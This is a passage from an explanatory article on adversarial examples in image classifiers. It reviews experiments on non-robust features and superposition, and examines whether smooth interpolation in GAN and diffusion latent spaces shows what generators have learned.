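4. Train a new network on the altered photographs with their new labels, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, this training set looks mislabelled. Yet the new network labelled 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly after training on the random labels and 43.7% after training on the shifted ones. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, against 96.6% for normal training.

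The 43.7% result is the more informative one. In the shifted version, every picture that looks like a dog is labelled "frog", so a network that learned from visible shapes would classify ordinary dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The network could only have learned to recognise dogs from the pictures labelled "dog", which look like deer and contain a faint alteration. If that alteration had only exploited a quirk of the first classifier, the new network would have learned nothing about real dogs from it.

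A second experiment instead tried to remove the faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues started with a classifier trained on attacked images, which is much harder to fool. For each training photograph, they took another at random and adjusted its pixels until the two photographs had matching representations in the robust classifier's last internal layer. The rebuilt picture should keep the patterns that the robust classifier uses, while other patterns should no longer predict the label. For comparison, they also rebuilt the photographs using an ordinary classifier. They then trained new networks on the rebuilt pictures using ordinary training, without attacks.

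| Training | Unaltered test photographs | Attacked, Euclidean budget 0.25 | Attacked, Euclidean budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from the ordinary classifier | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from the robust classifier | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| On attacked photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

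Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4% to 48%, so the usual training method doesn't produce fragile networks from every dataset. But the classifier trained on the rebuilt pictures was well under half as resistant to the stronger attack as the robust classifier, so the choice of pictures only partly explains the difference in robustness.

Useful non-robust features would also explain why attacks transfer, since two networks trained on similar photographs would find many of the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label set, whose images had been altered using a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those alterations were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

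### Leaks, copies and contaminated features

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments by other researchers, with replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested another explanation for the random-label result. An attack towards "cat" might make a picture very slightly more catlike in a way that people could recognise if it were stronger. With random labels, no other visible clue is related to the label, so a network could learn from this faint one. Goh trained a simple linear classifier on ten provably robust features alone. It reached 23.5% on ordinary test photographs after training on the random labels, so recognisable clues do account for some of the 63.3%. After training on the shifted labels it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so such clues do not explain the 43.7%.

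Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might simply be copying the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be copying weights. It may well be copying features, which is what they claim. A copied feature improves accuracy on ordinary photographs only if it predicts their labels.

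The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is less convincing than the experiments. Goh pointed out that it could cover a mixture of a robust, useful part, such as the shape of an ear, and a useless part that an attacker can change, even though the mixture contains no faint pattern that predicts anything. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but the shifted-label result rules out such mixtures as the whole explanation. An attack on one would change only the useless part, so the new network would learn to associate the ear with the wrong label.

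### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that another kind of adversarial example exists. The method uses ten extra networks, trained on the same task from different random starts. At each step, the attack changes the image so that the target network moves towards the wrong label while the ten others, on average, stay with the right one. In symbols, it lowers

L(f, x, wrong label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, right label),

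where L is the loss, f is the target network and the fᵢ are the ten others. Any pattern that all the networks use would push up the second term, so the attack has to rely on weaknesses peculiar to f.

With the budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as the standard attack. But it made a freshly trained network give the intended wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these images. The table shows how the newly trained networks labelled ordinary test photographs. For a dog, the correct label is "dog" and the shifted one is "frog".

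| Attack used to build the training set | Budget | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Ilyas and colleagues) | Euclidean, 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Standard (Nakkiran) | Euclidean, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Standard (Nakkiran) | Max-pixel, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring (Nakkiran) | Euclidean, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Non-transferring (Nakkiran) | Max-pixel, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

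After training on the non-transferring examples, the network called most dogs frogs, as expected from the labels. The alterations contained nothing that helped it recognise a real dog. The table also shows that the balance between visible shapes and faint patterns depends on the attack, even among standard attacks. In the third row, the new network followed the shapes more often.

Nakkiran also constructed a task with no faint patterns. The images are all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. Once it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer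 on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to bend its decision boundary around individual images, which brought the boundary close to nearly every image.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing defects from networks will not eliminate the problem. They also saw support for their account of transfer, because the examples that failed to transfer also taught a new network nothing. Both points hold, but the attack that avoids shared patterns succeeded almost every time within the usual limit on perturbation size. Even if someone deleted every useful non-robust feature from the photographs, an attacker could still find many adversarial examples by exploiting the networks' other weaknesses.

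### Do these features help any other kind of learning?

A pattern might predict labels but carry little information about what a picture shows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a real feature should help a network whatever task it trains on. They compared four kinds of training, the usual kind with labels and three without. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture, masked modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise.

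They rebuilt photographs from a robust classifier and from an ordinary one, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained networks on each set in all four ways. They then scored each network by fitting a linear classifier to its representations and dividing that classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training achieves on natural photographs. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, networks trained on robust features scored 0.880 with labels and 0.861 with diffusion. Networks trained on non-robust features scored 0.645 with labels but only 0.141 with diffusion. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

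Part of this gap comes from the design of the test. A picture rebuilt from an ordinary classifier still looks like the photograph it started from, and that photograph is unrelated to the picture's new label. Training without labels strongly encourages a network to represent what is plainly visible, but gives it little incentive to pick up a faint pattern left by a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that the pattern predicts labels in natural photographs, and the network's failure to pick it up doesn't disprove that.

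The results on transfer are harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer easily between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design is the same. If any network could find the faint patterns in the photographs, the training task should matter less. Li and colleagues call the patterns shortcuts tied to one kind of training. A reasonable interpretation is that the patterns are real, but the training task determines which ones a network relies on.

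They also retested the pictures rebuilt from robust classifiers, using AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, a network trained on them with labels was 18.9% accurate, close to the original 21.85%. With a max-pixel budget of 4/255, accuracy was much lower for all four kinds of training, including 3.5% for training with labels and 0.2% for contrastive learning. That budget is larger, allowing a Euclidean change of up to 0.87. Even so, good training pictures alone clearly don't make a network robust.

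### Small parts of recognisable things

A non-robust feature can still be part of something people recognise. The tip of a cat's whisker, for example, covers so few pixels that a small change can erase or fake it. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggested that many non-robust features respond to small patterns of this kind, which occur together with larger, recognisable ones, rather than to unrelated accidents of the dataset.

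To tell these apart, they trained a network on adversarial images with random labels, so it should learn only non-robust features. They then tested it on images rebuilt from a robust classifier, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the network had learned only accidents of the dataset, it should have done no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, it scored 21% to 23% on images rebuilt from classifiers of varying robustness. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, it scored 24% to 31%.

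Goh's leak could also produce this result, so Springer and colleagues repeated the test with shifted labels, which make visible shapes misleading. The nine-class network still got 22% to 24% right. On CIFAR-10 the figure fell to 11% to 14%, barely above chance. Some of the faint patterns therefore belong to recognisable things, but the evidence on CIFAR-10 is weak. The random-label network got 46.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs right, so about half of what it had learned did not carry over to the rebuilt pictures.

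### More features than dimensions

Even if a network learns sensible features, the way it stores them could make them easy to attack.

Many researchers think of a feature inside a network as a direction in latent space. A later layer can measure how strongly the feature is present by how far the representation extends in that direction. If two features have directions at right angles, the strength of one doesn't affect the measurement of the other. But a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions that are all at right angles, and networks often need more. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a representation of 512 numbers, so some of the directions must overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions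 in this way is called superposition.

If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

The second part, interference, usually does little harm because most features are absent from most pictures. A photograph of a bird, for example, contains no teapots or traffic lights.

Suppose that 100 other features each overlap the reading for "bird" by 0.1. An ordinary photograph might contain two of them at a full strength of 1, which adds 0.2 to the reading, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.3. An attacker changes all 100 by 0.05, each in the direction that raises the reading. This adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the network now detects a bird. If the directions were random, the total would typically be about 0.05. This is the earlier linear argument about many small changes, applied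 to features instead of pixels.

How much the overlap helps the attacker depends on which norm limits the perturbation. The 100 nudges have a combined Euclidean length of 0.5, and a change of the same length to the bird feature alone would also raise its reading by 0.5. The best mixture of the two with that length raises it by 0.71, so the overlap adds about 40%. If each feature can instead change by at most 0.05, nudging the bird feature alone raises its reading by 0.05, while nudging every feature raises it by 0.55, which is 11 times as much.

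### Does superposition cause fragility, or the reverse?

Researchers can't yet control how much superposition a large network has, so the best evidence comes from toy models. Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard one in 2022. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that as superposition formed in this toy model, the model became more than three times as vulnerable to attack.

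Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took the experiment further. Their network receives 100 numbers, each standing for one feature, compresses them into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct the original 100. When every feature is always present, the network stores only a few, in separate directions. When features are rare, it stores more of them in overlapping directions. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying how rare the features were to produce different amounts of superposition, then attacked each network with input changes a tenth as long as the average input. The attacks generally did more damage to networks with more superposition, except for a dip in damage where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

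They also tested for the reverse effect. Training the toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced the number of features per hidden dimension. In one pair they compared in detail, features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large learned set. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for versions of ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They also found that attacked images activated more of the learned directions. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for images attacked in many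 small steps.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect. A robust network's activations might vary along fewer directions in general, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not features overlap. The autoencoder might also use many directions for an attacked image because the activations are unusual. The single-step attack raised the count only from 126 to 128. Gorton and Lewis accept that they can't say how much of a real network's fragility comes from superposition.

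Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the stored features with the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. In the same toy model, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 inputs by 6.0 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. After training on attacked inputs, the network dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity tested. An ordinarily trained network kept all 100 at two of these levels. On this account, training on attacked inputs reduces superposition because it leaves the network with fewer features to store.

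The clean result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. The attack could move an input by roughly 1, several times the largest value that any of the 70 weak features could take. This was enough to swamp them completely, so keeping them didn't help the network. Unlike the features in the original definition, the toy features also don't predict a label, because the network is trained only to reconstruct its input. Elimadi acknowledges that the result still needs testing in real networks.

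### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues worked with a small classifier whose correct answers are always known. Each input consists of blocks of numbers, one block per class, and the correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. For such a network, they calculated the change that moves an input from class j towards class k most efficiently. It is proportional to

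Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where W is the matrix that maps the input to the narrow layer and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the scores of the two classes. They then ran projected gradient descent and compared its attacks with the formula, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions the agreement was 0.97, and with 90 classes in 30 dimensions it was 0.92.

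The high agreement is weaker evidence for superposition's role than it seems, because the formula gives the best attack on any network of this linear type, including one whose directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

A control experiment gives better evidence. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. In this setting, superposition was enough to create adversarial examples, and they disappeared when it was removed.

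Experiments with the same network suggest that attacks can also transfer because correlations in the data lead separately trained networks to arrange the classes similarly. When the input numbers were independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When some classes tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, so that neighbours often appeared together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks might then exploit overlaps that differ from one training run to the next, though these experiments don't test that.

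Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predict how an attack changes the scores of classes it isn't aimed at. For example, an attack that changed the classification of an image from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with a 2-dimensional layer, but only 0.16 with 10 dimensions, one for each class.

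The network with the 2-dimensional layer is a poor classifier, with 58.7% clean accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the 10-dimensional one. Without any narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 with the mildest weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. It rose to 0.79 as a stronger penalty reduced the number of dimensions the representation used. So overlap between the class directions explains little of what an attack does in the networks most like ordinary ones. Overlap in earlier layers might explain more, but this method doesn't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

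### What would count as a repair?

Whether the features are wrong depends on which explanation is correct. If an attack reverses patterns that really predict the label, the network has learned sound statistics from the data, but it uses evidence that people ignore or cannot see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, takes this view and suggests that the cause may lie partly in the limits of human perception. More photographs of the same kind would not help, because the faint patterns would predict their labels too. People have to specify which patterns the network should not use, for example by training it on attacked images. Ilyas and colleagues add that while an ordinary network relies on such patterns, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

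If the attack instead exploits a boundary that the network has bent around mislabelled examples, the problem is that the network has fit the wrong labels. Cleaner labels or stopping training earlier should help, as they did with Nakkiran's black and white squares. This kind of error doesn't show whether the network has learned the right features for recognising a dog, since the squares network had learned the right rule before further training distorted its boundary.

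Superposition could make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples even if its features are good. A network could have a good feature for "bird" and still classify something else as a bird when enough unrelated features interfere with it. Keeping the features separate would require wider layers or fewer features. Gorton and Lewis expect a significant tradeoff either way, because superposition lets a network perform like a much larger one.

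## What does smooth interpolation in an image generator show?

Much of the evidence for the continuity view comes from image generators, in which a code halfway between the codes of two faces produces a third face. If the training method forces a generator to be smooth, then smoothness alone is weak evidence about what the generator has learned.

### Why generators tend to be smooth

A variational autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder that learn together to turn photographs into short codes and rebuild them. In a plain autoencoder each photograph gets a single code, and the decoder can produce rubbish from any other code, however close. The variational version prevents this by adding noise. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives

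z = μ + σ · n,

where n is a fresh random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder has to rebuild the photograph from whatever z it receives, so all the codes around μ must decode to nearly the same picture. If two photographs have codes so close that their clouds of noise overlap, the decoder can't tell which one to rebuild, and the best it can do is to output a mixture. A mixture of two similar photographs is nearly right for both, so training favours placing similar photographs next to each other.

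The encoder could escape the noise by shrinking σ to almost nothing or by moving the means far apart. A second term in the loss discourages both. For each number in the code it adds

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

which is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. Shrinking σ to 0.01 costs 4.1, and moving μ to 3 costs 4.5. This pull towards one shared bell curve packs the codes together, so that few gaps remain between them. The packing can go wrong, however. Gu, Mardani and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Latent Diffusability via Fisher Geometry*, note that it can force very different images into neighbouring codes.

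A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. (The name is unrelated to adversarial examples.) Its generator turns random codes into images, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell these images from photographs, and the generator learns to fool it. Each layer of the generator is a continuous function, so the whole generator is continuous. The basic method doesn't require the image to change slowly as the code changes, but training draws codes from all over the latent space, so the generator also has to fool the discriminator with the images between any two others.

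A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, using a network trained to remove noise from images. Under a deterministic procedure such as DDIM, the same starting noise always gives the same picture, so the noise works as a code for the picture. *L3DR* (2026) proves that if the network has a finite Lipschitz constant, so does the whole process from noise to picture. But the stretching can build up from step to step, as it does across the layers of AlexNet. If each of 50 steps stretched the distance between two points by a factor of 1.2, the whole process would stretch it by a factor of about 9,100.

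### Arithmetic with faces

In 2015, Radford and colleagues interpolated between the codes of an early GAN and also added and subtracted them. They took the average code for a few generated images of men with glasses, subtracted the average for men without glasses, and added the average for women without glasses. From the result, the GAN generated images of women with glasses. The idea for this arithmetic came from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, in which "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" gives roughly "Rome". *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann, 2017) reports that researchers went on to use such experiments as evidence that generators do more than memorise their training data.

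These demonstrations made the continuity view attractive, but they were pictures that readers had to judge by eye. They also followed straight lines through the latent space, which are a poor choice of path.

### Why a straight line can mislead

Many generators take a code of 512 numbers, each drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The typical length of a code is the square root of the number of values, √512 or 22.6, and it hardly varies because the large and small numbers average out. Two such codes are also nearly at right angles, so their midpoint has a length of about 22.6/√2, or 16. Fewer than one random code in 10²² is that short, so the generator has had practically no training on codes like the midpoint. If the midpoint gives a bad picture, the cause may be the choice of path.

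Kilcher and colleagues tested an extreme version of this problem by picking pairs of codes on opposite sides of the latent space, so that the straight line between them ran through the centre. The pictures from the middle of the line were garbage, and the discriminator's scores dropped sharply there. When the latent space had fewer dimensions, the same kind of path gave satisfactory pictures, which fits the explanation.

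The usual remedy, which White proposed in 2016, is spherical interpolation. Instead of cutting through the sphere on which the codes lie, the path follows its surface:

slerp(z₁, z₂; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) · z₁ + sin(tθ) · z₂] / sin θ,

where θ is the angle between the two codes and t runs from 0 to 1. At the halfway point this equals the ordinary midpoint divided by cos(θ/2). For codes at right angles it restores the length from 16 to 22.6.

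Kilcher and colleagues found that spherical paths between opposite codes stayed realistic but often passed through faces unrelated to either end. Random codes in 512 dimensions rarely have this problem, because the angle between them is usually within a few degrees of 90. The researchers preferred to change the distribution of the codes so that more of them fell near the centre. Straight paths then worked, and their midpoints tended to be ordinary-looking faces seen from the front.

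### Measuring how evenly a picture changes

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), who introduced the face generator StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, pointed out that interpolation pictures gave no way to compare generators in numbers. They proposed a measure called perceptual path length. It takes a tiny step along the path between two random codes and measures how much the picture changes:

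path length = average of (1/ε²) · d(G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t)), G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t + ε))).

Here G is the generator, t is a random position on the path, and ε is 0.0001. The distance d is a weighted difference between the two pictures' representations in VGG16, an image classifier, with the weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Karras and colleagues averaged over 100,000 samples.

Because d behaves like a squared distance, the path length is an average squared speed, and sudden changes raise it steeply. If a picture changes at a steady speed of 20, the path length is 400. If it makes the same total change in a tenth of the path and does not change for the rest, its speed in that tenth is 200 and the path length is 4,000.

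StyleGAN uses a small mapping network to turn the random input code into an intermediate code, then generates the picture from that. Interpolation can use either code. Karras and colleagues interpolated between intermediate codes along straight lines, because these codes don't lie on a sphere. The table gives their results for faces, where lower scores mean smoother interpolation.

| Generator | Codes interpolated | Whole path | Ends of the path only |
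|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Input | 412.0 | 415.3 |
| Traditional with mapping network | Input | 896.2 | 902.0 |
| Traditional with mapping network | Intermediate | 324.5 | 212.2 |
| StyleGAN without added noise | Intermediate | 446.2 | 376.6 |
| StyleGAN with added noise | Intermediate | 200.5 | 160.6 |
| Final StyleGAN | Intermediate | 234.0 | 195.9 |

The second and third rows describe the same generator producing the same faces, but by this measure it is nearly three times as smooth when the path runs through the intermediate codes. Karras and colleagues explain that the input codes have to fill a bell curve. If the training photographs include no long-haired men, the generator has to bend the latent space so that no input code produces one. The intermediate codes can leave the region for long-haired men empty. The smoothness of a latent space therefore depends on which layer we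 measure, as well as on what the generator has learned.

The "added noise" is a separate random input that determines details such as the exact position of each hair. Once the code no longer had to control these details, the path length fell from 446.2 to 200.5. Much of the earlier roughness may therefore have come from hairs and freckles shifting, which matters little to whether the generator has a sound concept of a face.

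The last column shows a weakness of the intermediate space, whose paths are rougher overall than at their ends. This is probably because the mapping network may never produce some of the points between two intermediate codes, so the generator was not trained on them, much as with the short midpoints above.

The measure has other limits. A generator that produced the same face for every code would score a perfect zero. As StyleGAN trained longer, its faces as a group matched real ones better but the path length slowly rose, so realism can improve while smoothness gets worse. For individual pictures, the two tend to go together. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) presents examples in which pictures with a low path length look better than those with a high one. The distance d also relies on a classifier, and classifiers of this kind are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

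### Gradual change and plausible pictures

A generator's pictures can change gradually without all being plausible, or the reverse, but people often treat the two properties as a single finding.

*Smooth Diffusion* (2023) measures smoothness by generating 11 pictures from equally spaced codes and checking how much the pixel distance between consecutive pictures varies. A crossfade, in which one photograph of a face fades out while another fades in, would get a perfect score because every step changes the pixels by the same amount. But a crossfade requires no knowledge of faces, and its middle picture is just the two faces overlaid.

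Good generators can produce crossfades too, as Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025) proved for diffusion models in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*. The starting noise has as many numbers as the picture, and the deterministic process that turns one into the other is reversible. Every possible picture, including every frame of a crossfade, therefore has a code, which is the noise that generates it. The path between two codes that changes the pixels least in total is always the crossfade, so we can conclude almost nothing from a continuous path through latent space alone.

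Plausible intermediate pictures are better evidence, because no training photograph shows the people in them. Researchers also choose the spherical path before they see the pictures along it, so they can't pick a path because its pictures look good.

This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the midpoint of a spherical path is a typical random code. A plausible face there shows that the generator can make convincing new faces, but any random sample would show the same. Interpolation also shows that the new face resembles the faces at both ends and that the changes between them are gradual. Both have to hold, because a generator that had only memorised photographs could also produce a plausible picture at every point by jumping from one stored photograph to the next.

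*Latent Iterative Refinement Flow* (2025) found this pattern in a face generator trained by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. As the code changed steadily, the generated face stayed nearly the same for a while, then switched abruptly to a different person's face that closely resembled a training photograph. Every frame was plausible, but the generator had largely learned to copy its training photographs. A modified training method produced more gradual transitions.

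Other generators of the same family do learn more than copies of their training pictures. *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (2026) trained pairs of models on separate halves of a dataset and gave both models the same starting noise. Across 4,000 pairs of pictures, the average similarity stayed above 0.72, compared with 0.37 for unrelated pairs. Because the two models had no training pictures in common, this similarity must come from regularities that the two halves share or from the training method, rather than from copying the same pictures.

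Faces are also an unusually easy case. StyleGAN trained on photographs that software had aligned and cropped so that the eyes and mouth were always in about the same place. *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) interpolated between a variational autoencoder's codes for photographs of faces, and found the results reliable only when the two faces were aligned and similar in structure. With other pairs, the intermediate pictures were often incoherent.

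Interpolation becomes harder still when nothing real lies between the two ends. Liu, Sangineto and colleagues studied StarGAN v2, a network that can turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, in *Smooth Image-to-Image Translations with Latent Space Interpolations* (2022). Halfway between the two, the images often showed unrealistic animals or changed abruptly. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of training photographs of animals between cat and dog. They made the transitions smoother by pulling the codes closer together and by training on mixtures of codes from both kinds of animal. The in-between animals then looked coherent, but there are no real ones to compare them with.

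### Sudden boundaries in Stable Diffusion

The strongest evidence against smooth latent spaces comes from Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*. They mapped small parts of the latent space of Dreamshaper 8, a version of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5:

1. Draw three random starting noises, z₀, z₁ and z₂. These define a flat slice of the latent space, z = z₀ + α(z₁ − z₀) + β(z₂ − z₀), with α and β between 0 and 1. Rescale each z to avoid the short codes that straight lines produce.
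2. Generate 60,000 pictures from random points on the slice, with the same prompt and no further randomness.
3. Pass the pictures through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The distances between their CLIP representations give an estimate of how easily one could tell which point on the slice a picture came from.
4. Train a small network to find a single function of α and β that reproduces these estimates. The curvature of this function at each point gives a local measure of distance, in which two neighbouring points are far apart if their pictures are easy to tell apart.
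5. Look for places where the slopes of the function change abruptly, and calculate the shortest paths across the slice.

Lobashev and colleagues had first tested the method on two physics models whose behaviour was already known, including a standard model of a magnet. It recovered the known results more accurately than two alternative methods.

On the diffusion model, they found regions in which the pictures changed slowly and the shortest paths were almost straight. They call these regions phases, by analogy with ice and water. Between phases, the picture changed abruptly. At one boundary, tiny changes in the code switched the picture back and forth between a mountain and a lion. When they magnified this boundary, they found patches of each picture inside the other's region. Similar patterns reappeared at spacings from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁸, the limit of the computer's precision, and they describe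 the boundary as a fractal.

This shows that a small move in latent space can make a large change in the picture. The picture doesn't pass through plausible intermediates as it changes from a mountain to a lion, and a code near the boundary is about as sensitive as an image near its closest adversarial example. But the prompt was only "High quality picture, 4k, detailed", so the noise alone determined the subject, which makes boundaries between subjects more likely. Changes among faces, or among lions, could still be smooth.

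The finest detail of the fractal pattern is less certain than the boundary. Lobashev and colleagues mention half-precision arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. If they stored the starting noise in this format, a shift of 10⁻⁵ would leave most of its values unchanged and move the rest to the next available number, a much larger step than the intended shift. This rounding could scatter the two subjects along the boundary even if the underlying function's boundary were simple.

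Another limitation is that the experiment covered only three two-dimensional slices, all with one prompt, while the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally has 16,384 dimensions. A gradual path outside a slice might connect two phases that a boundary separates on it. The method is hard to extend to more dimensions because it relies on a theorem that guarantees a suitable function only in two. The theorem also assumes a smooth distance measure, so it doesn't apply at the boundaries. The map can show where changes are abrupt, but its exact distances there aren't reliable.

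Three further checks by Lobashev and colleagues bear on how general the boundaries are:

- A network that compared pixels, not meaning, recovered the position of each picture on the slice and showed no boundaries. The boundaries appeared with every network they tried for extracting features from the pictures.
- Adding a little randomness during generation blurred the boundaries, because each code then stood for a range of pictures.
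- StyleGAN3, a later GAN in the StyleGAN series, showed a single phase. Since StyleGAN models usually train on one kind of picture, this may reflect narrower training data as much as a better design.

The reliance on CLIP calls for some caution because its distances don't always match what people see. *ELROND* (2026) moved the text input of another diffusion model, SDXL, in a straight line from "Person" to "Old person". The pictures changed smoothly to the eye, but their path through CLIP's latent space was strongly curved. However, a curved path doesn't imply a sudden jump, and the switch from mountain to lion is visible without CLIP.

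### Why separate kinds of picture produce jumps

Lobashev and colleagues suggest that the boundaries arise because the starting noise forms a single cloud, while natural images form separate clusters. In their one-dimensional example, the code is a random number from a standard bell curve, and the output must fall into one of two narrower bell curves, centred on −1 and 1, each with standard deviation σ. A perfect generator sends negative codes to the left cluster and positive codes to the right one. Lobashev and colleagues show that nearby points on either side of zero separate faster as the clusters get narrower.

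In this example we can calculate how steep the generator has to be. At the boundary, the output changes

σ · exp(1/(2σ²))

times as fast as the code. With σ = 0.5 the clusters overlap and the factor is 3.7. With σ = 0.2 it is about 54,000, and the output travels from −0.5 to 0.5 while the code moves by only 0.016. The generator is still continuous, as the result in *L3DR* requires, but in practice the transition looks like a jump. The example accounts for steep boundaries, though not for fractal ones, since the boundary here is a single point.

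Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. A generator with a small Lipschitz constant can't give substantial probability to many outputs that are far apart. To cover them all, it must either change sharply between them or produce some outputs that belong to none. The paper concerns robots that learn from demonstrations. A robot arm can often reach the same spot with its joints in two quite different positions, and the average of the two may miss the spot. Similarly, an image generator that covers both mountains and lions must either jump from one to the other or produce some hybrids.

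This also weakens Fawzi and colleagues' theorem about smooth generators, because its guarantee is meaningless when the generator's Lipschitz constant is very large. A steep boundary between cats and dogs acts much like a gap between classes, which Fawzi and colleagues named as a possible exception. A robust classifier could therefore exist if the generator is smooth within each class but changes sharply between classes.

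### Newer models and attempted repairs

In *Geometric Decoupling*, Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) compared how two more recent diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, handle ordinary prompts and odd ones, such as a melting chair or a fish with legs. They moved between pairs of random starting noises along the spherical path in about 20 steps. At each step, they measured how far the finished picture moved in the compressed form that these models use to generate pictures.

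| | Ordinary prompts | Odd prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of the path | 5.37 | 6.24 |
| Distance between the first and last picture | about 0.95 | about 0.95 |
| Average step | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Largest step | 0.53 | 0.57 |

They compared the same noises under both kinds of prompt and found that paths were about 18% longer under the odd prompts. They interpret this as a sign of a brittle latent space with abrupt transitions, but the figures are better evidence of longer paths than of abrupt transitions. The ratio of the largest step to the average step is about two for ordinary prompts and slightly lower for odd ones, so the odd paths are rougher throughout. The largest step itself was bigger under the odd prompt in only 57% of cases.

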